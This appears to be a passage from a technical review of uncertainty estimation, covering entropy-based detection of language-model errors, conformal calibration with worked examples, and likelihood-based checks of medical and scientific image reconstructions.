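No measure caught every error. For the base version of Mistral-7B on these questions, 40% of the errors counted as certain by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. For the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 29% and 31%, so semantic entropy no longer had an advantage. In the earlier study, instruction training raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers. About a fifth of the base model's errors on trivia questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained model's errors had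 one of at least 0.9.

### Reasoning and long answers

When a model writes out its reasoning, token entropy can also indicate where an error begins. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divided reasoning into segments and found that average entropy rose sharply at the first error and was higher in the invalid segments that followed than in valid ones. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found higher entropy for wrong predictions than for right ones at critical steps in seven multi-step tasks. This held for four models, including Qwen3-8B.

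These are differences in averages, so the entropies of valid and invalid steps may still overlap a great deal. A model may have high entropy because there are several good ways to continue. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model may also have low entropy because it has settled too early on a wrong approach. The paper therefore looks at how entropy changes from step to step instead of how high it is.

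Evidence on models trained to reason at length is limited. Most of the AUROCs above come from models with fewer than 15 billion weights, which are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. If self-consistent errors remain as models improve, these figures may overstate how well these signals would work on the strongest models.

Errors are also harder to detect in long answers. A one-page biography may contain thirty claims, two of them false. Averaging the token entropy over the page would dilute any signal from the false claims. Two sampled biographies would almost never have exactly the same meaning, so semantic entropy would be high even if every claim were true. A detector would have to split the text into claims and score each one separately. Villani and colleagues tested only short answers and left long ones as an open problem.

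## Can calibration or outside checks repair a poor uncertainty estimate?

If a model's uncertainty estimates are too small, one can measure the shortfall on cases with known answers and enlarge the estimates to match. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that holds even for a bad model. It works with any kind of uncertainty estimate, including the spread of diffusion samples and the variance from a Jacobian.

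### Conformal calibration step by step

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for a single number with an estimate $\hat x$ and a stated uncertainty $u$, such as the volume of a tumour:

1. Set aside $n$ cases with known true values $x_i$ that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, divide the error by the stated uncertainty to get a score, $s_i=|x_i-\hat x_i|/u_i$.
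3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
4. For a new case, report the interval $\hat x\pm q\,u$.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, $q$ is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If $q$ is 2.5, a tumour with an estimated volume of 20 ml and a stated uncertainty of 2 ml gets an interval from 15 to 25 ml.

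If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases and no scores tie, then

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{the interval contains the true value})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof is a counting argument that doesn't depend on the model's quality. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a ranking with the other 99. The interval contains the true value if the new score is among the lowest 90, which happens with a probability of exactly 90%.

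Images need a different procedure because errors at neighbouring pixels are not independent. Imaging researchers usually choose the smallest multiplier that keeps the average share of missed pixels in the calibration images below a limit, which they set slightly below $\alpha$ to allow for chance. With 1,000 independent images and a simple margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, the calibration average must be at most 6.6% to ensure, with 90% confidence, that the average on new images is at most 10%.

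### What the guarantee does not promise

The 90% coverage is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage on all future patients varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each patient or each part of an image. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, intervals could contain the truth for every patient without the disease and for none with it, and still reach 90% coverage. Similarly, accurate intervals for easy background pixels can offset errors in the tissue.

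The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the intervals contain the truth for 95% of healthy patients and 45% of patients with tumours. If 10% of the calibration patients have tumours, the overall coverage is 90%. At a cancer clinic where half the patients have tumours, it falls to 70%, even with the same scanner and model. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this failure by changing the mix of diagnoses in a test set. Coverage also fell short when the images came from a different domain.

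A hospital can recalibrate an uncertainty estimate with new cases from its own patients, but only if it has the true values for those cases. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* notes that this requirement limits the use of conformal methods when a new kind of input first appears. Even without a shift in the inputs, *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that average coverage does not imply coverage within subgroups.

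### One multiplier cannot fix the ranking

Calibrating with a single multiplier doesn't change how the pixels rank by uncertainty. In the ten-pixel image, where tissue pixels with smaller errors had higher uncertainty, a multiplier of 4 would make every interval contain the true value. But the tissue pixel with the smallest error would still have the widest interval, so a radiologist using the map would still look there first.

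Adding the same amount to every interval also leaves their order unchanged. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores give valid coverage, because calibration makes the sets large enough, but the sets are useless.

### Quantile regression for MRI

Better ranking has to come from improving the estimate before calibration. On knee MRI, Giannakopoulos and colleagues got a much better ranking by predicting upper and lower limits with quantile regression than by predicting the size of the error. Neither method uses a generative model.

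Quantile regression can train a network to predict the 95th percentile by penalizing a prediction that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is smallest when the true value lies below the prediction 95% of the time.

The table gives the multiplier that calibration chose and the Spearman correlation with the error on test scans, after the researchers blurred both maps.

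| Scan and acceleration | Predicted quantity | Multiplier | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 2× | Limits | 1.31 | 0.70 |
| Brain, 4× | Limits | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| Brain, 10× | Limits | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Brain, 4× | Error size | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| Knee, 4× | Limits | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Knee, 4× | Error size | 0.82 | 0.26 |

A rescaling multiplier close to 1 does not show that an uncertainty map is good. For brain images, the network that predicted error size needed almost no rescaling, but it ranked pixels less well than the network that predicted interval limits, whose intervals were much too narrow before rescaling.

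The small calibration set for knees can't have caused the poor correlation for error size, because calibration applies a single multiplier, which does not affect the correlation. The limits for knees also ranked errors well after calibration on the same 50 scans. Giannakopoulos and colleagues attribute the poor correlation to the size of this set, compared with 689 scans for brains, but the smaller training set for knees, or the way the error-size network learned, is a more likely cause.

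The study doesn't report coverage on the test scans, so it shows how well the maps rank errors but not whether the calibrated intervals reached their target coverage. The multiplier changed little when the calibration set was smaller. For brains at sixfold acceleration, it was 1.59 with the full set, 1.63 with half of it and 1.58 with a quarter.

When the researchers added an artificial bright lesion to the brain images, the uncertainty rose markedly around it. But the network that predicts the limits receives only the reconstructed image, not the raw measurements. If a reconstruction hides one patient's lesion and is identical to a healthy patient's, both patients get the same uncertainty map. Giannakopoulos and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty is unreliable when the reconstruction is confidently wrong.

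### Calibration that varies across the image

In *QUTCC*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) train one network to predict any requested percentile. They start with the 5th and 95th percentiles as interval limits, then adjust them until the intervals miss the target share of pixels in the calibration images. For MRI, the final limits were the 3.8th and 95.7th percentiles. The adjustment widens some pixels' intervals more than others, so it can change how pixels rank by uncertainty, but only in ways the network has learned.

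With a target of at most 10% misses, the intervals missed 9.9% of pixel values in the test MRI scans. On average, they were only about 1% narrower than intervals made with a single multiplier. The largest reduction in width, about 15%, was for microscope images with simulated Poisson noise, which is stronger in brighter areas. But the narrower intervals missed 9.3% of the values in those images, compared with 4.9% for the single-multiplier intervals, so part of the reduction came from allowing more misses.

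For the same Poisson task, calibration moved the requested percentiles almost to 0 and 100. The network's original "5th percentile" was therefore far from a true 5th percentile, and this was apparent only from the calibration images.

The averages can also hide large differences between images. For phase microscopy, which measures how cells delay light, the miss rate was 9.8% with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. That deviation probably describes variation between images, in which case some images had far more misses than the target.

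In one MRI example, the reconstruction contained a feature that was absent from the true image, and uncertainty was high in that region with both the single multiplier and the adjustable percentiles. Ye and colleagues show images of several more such cases, but they do not report how strongly uncertainty correlates with error, how many hallucinations fell in regions marked as certain, or how many uncertain regions were correct. They warn that the model may be wrongly certain about rare or unfamiliar cases.

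### Rejecting reconstructions that contradict the measurement

Conformal calibration uses other patients' scans. Another approach checks a reconstruction against the patient's own measurement. Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, do this for CT, where the scanner records X-ray views one after another. Before each new view, a model reconstructs the object from the earlier views and predicts the new one. The method keeps a running total, $\beta$, of the negative log-probability of each new view under these predictions. It then accepts an image $x$ as plausible if

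$$L(x)\le\beta+\ln\frac1\delta$$

where $L(x)$ is the negative log-probability of the same views if $x$ were the true image. With $\delta=0.05$, the method rejects an image if the recorded views are more than 20 times as probable under the running predictions as under that image.

The true image stays in the accepted set throughout the scan with a probability of at least 95%. This is because, for the true image, the ratio of the two probabilities has an expected value of 1 after every view. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 20 during a scan is therefore at most 5%.

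This probability is over the random noise in repeated scans of one object, so the guarantee applies to each patient and needs no calibration set. It also doesn't require a correct prior. A poor model predicts the next view badly, which raises $\beta$ and makes the method accept more images. A wrong prior therefore makes this test too lenient, while the same error can make a posterior variance far too small. The guarantee still requires a correct description of the scanner and its noise.

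Gätzner and Kirschner tested the method on simulated scans of computer chips, composite materials and lungs, with 100 test images of each. The method wrongly rejected the true image in fewer than 5% of scans. A diffusion model gave the smallest sets of accepted images. For chips at high exposure, its sets usually excluded even a copy of the true image rotated by one degree. With a classical reconstruction method, the sets still included copies rotated by more than four degrees.

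The test can still be very lenient. For chips at the highest exposure, $\beta$ exceeded the true image's $L$ by about 44,000 on average, even with the diffusion model. An image could therefore pass even if it made the recorded views $e^{44{,}000}$ times less probable than the true image does. This averages to a factor of about six for each of the roughly 24,000 detector readings.

The researchers also used the test to detect hallucinations, which they defined as generated images the test rejects. The accepted images were closer to the truth on average than the rejected ones. But this definition makes it impossible to tell how many false details the test missed. Gätzner and Kirschner acknowledge that the guarantee limits how often the test wrongly rejects the truth, and that an accepted image may still contain artefacts.

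### Testing the prior with a single measurement

When the signal was 10 and the prior had mean 0 and variance 1, the measurement's low probability under that prior showed that the prior was wrong. This probability, called the evidence, is hard to compute for images. *Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection* (2026) notes that the simplest method, averaging over samples from the prior, needs exponentially many samples in high dimensions.

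Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, avoid this by splitting one measurement $y$ into two noisier ones. They draw artificial noise $w$ with the same variance as the real noise and compute

$$y^+=y+w,\qquad y^-=y-w$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the errors in $y^+$ and $y^-$ are independent, because the real noise makes them vary together exactly as much as $w$ makes them vary in opposite directions. One can therefore reconstruct the image from $y^-$ and test whether the reconstruction predicts $y^+$.

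In the Gaussian example, both new measurements are typically near 10 and have a noise variance of 2. Given $y^-=10$, the model estimates a signal of 3.3 and predicts $y^+$ with a standard deviation of 1.6. The measured $y^+$ is about four standard deviations from the predicted value, which is strong evidence against the prior. Sprunck and colleagues report high detection accuracy in tests on blurred photographs and MRI.

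Wang and Bouman estimate how far a prior is wrong in a direction that the user proposes. They define a strength $a$, where 0 is the original prior and 1 is the largest change under consideration, such as a bright extra spot beside a black hole. Then they train a diffusion model on images with all strengths of this change. Given a measurement, they draw reconstructions using the whole range, calculate which strengths could have produced each one, and average the results. This gives

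$$p(a\mid y)\propto p(a)\,p(y\mid a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of each strength before the measurement, and $p(y\mid a)$ is the evidence for that strength.

The test used simulated earthquake data and a prior that contained only flat layers of rock. The proposed change was an elliptical magma chamber. The method found the chambers when they were present and added none when the rock had only flat layers. When the true geology contained curved layers and faults, it added ellipses where they resembled the real features. A high strength therefore shows that the change helps explain the data, but the explanation may still be wrong.

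For the black hole M87*, Wang and Bouman compared the estimated strength of an extra spot with estimates for 64 simulated black holes that had none. The estimate from the real data was higher than 96.9% of the simulated ones (all but about two) on each of the first two observation days, and higher than 95.3% and 89.1% on the other two. This is suggestive evidence of a spot, and it is strengthened by the estimated spot's consistent position southwest of the ring. For an elliptical ring, the real data ranked between the 50th and 88th percentiles, which is unremarkable.

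### Errors that do not affect the measurement

All the checks against the measurement depend on $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the measurement given an image. If two images would produce the same measurements, this probability is the same for both, so the CT test must accept both or reject both. The measurements of the healthy brain and the one with a small cyst differ by less than the noise, so the test would almost always accept both.

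The same limit applies to tests of the prior. The scanner records $\alpha$ but not $\beta$. The patient whose disease reversed the usual relation between them had an ordinary $\alpha$, so both parts of a split measurement would agree with the model. Sprunck and colleagues also propose directly comparing the reconstructions from the two parts, including what the scanner does not record. But if the model infers the same wrong $\beta$ from both parts, the reconstructions will agree too.

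With Wang and Bouman's method, a user could propose a change in the relation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The evidence would be equal for every strength of that change, so the user would at least learn that the data cannot settle the question. A change that affects both the recorded and unrecorded parts is riskier, because Wang and Bouman show that the best fit to the recorded part can make the prior worse for the unrecorded part.

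Conformal calibration can account for these errors because it uses the complete truth for the calibration cases, but only on average. If the relation is reversed in 1% of patients, the multiplier for 90% intervals around $\beta$ rises only from 1.64 to 1.69, and the intervals still miss $\beta$ for most of those patients. If the relation is reversed in 20% of patients, the multiplier rises to about 9.5, and the intervals become nearly six times as wide for everyone. The intervals don't show which patients have the disease in either case. Identifying those patients would require another measurement that records $\beta$.
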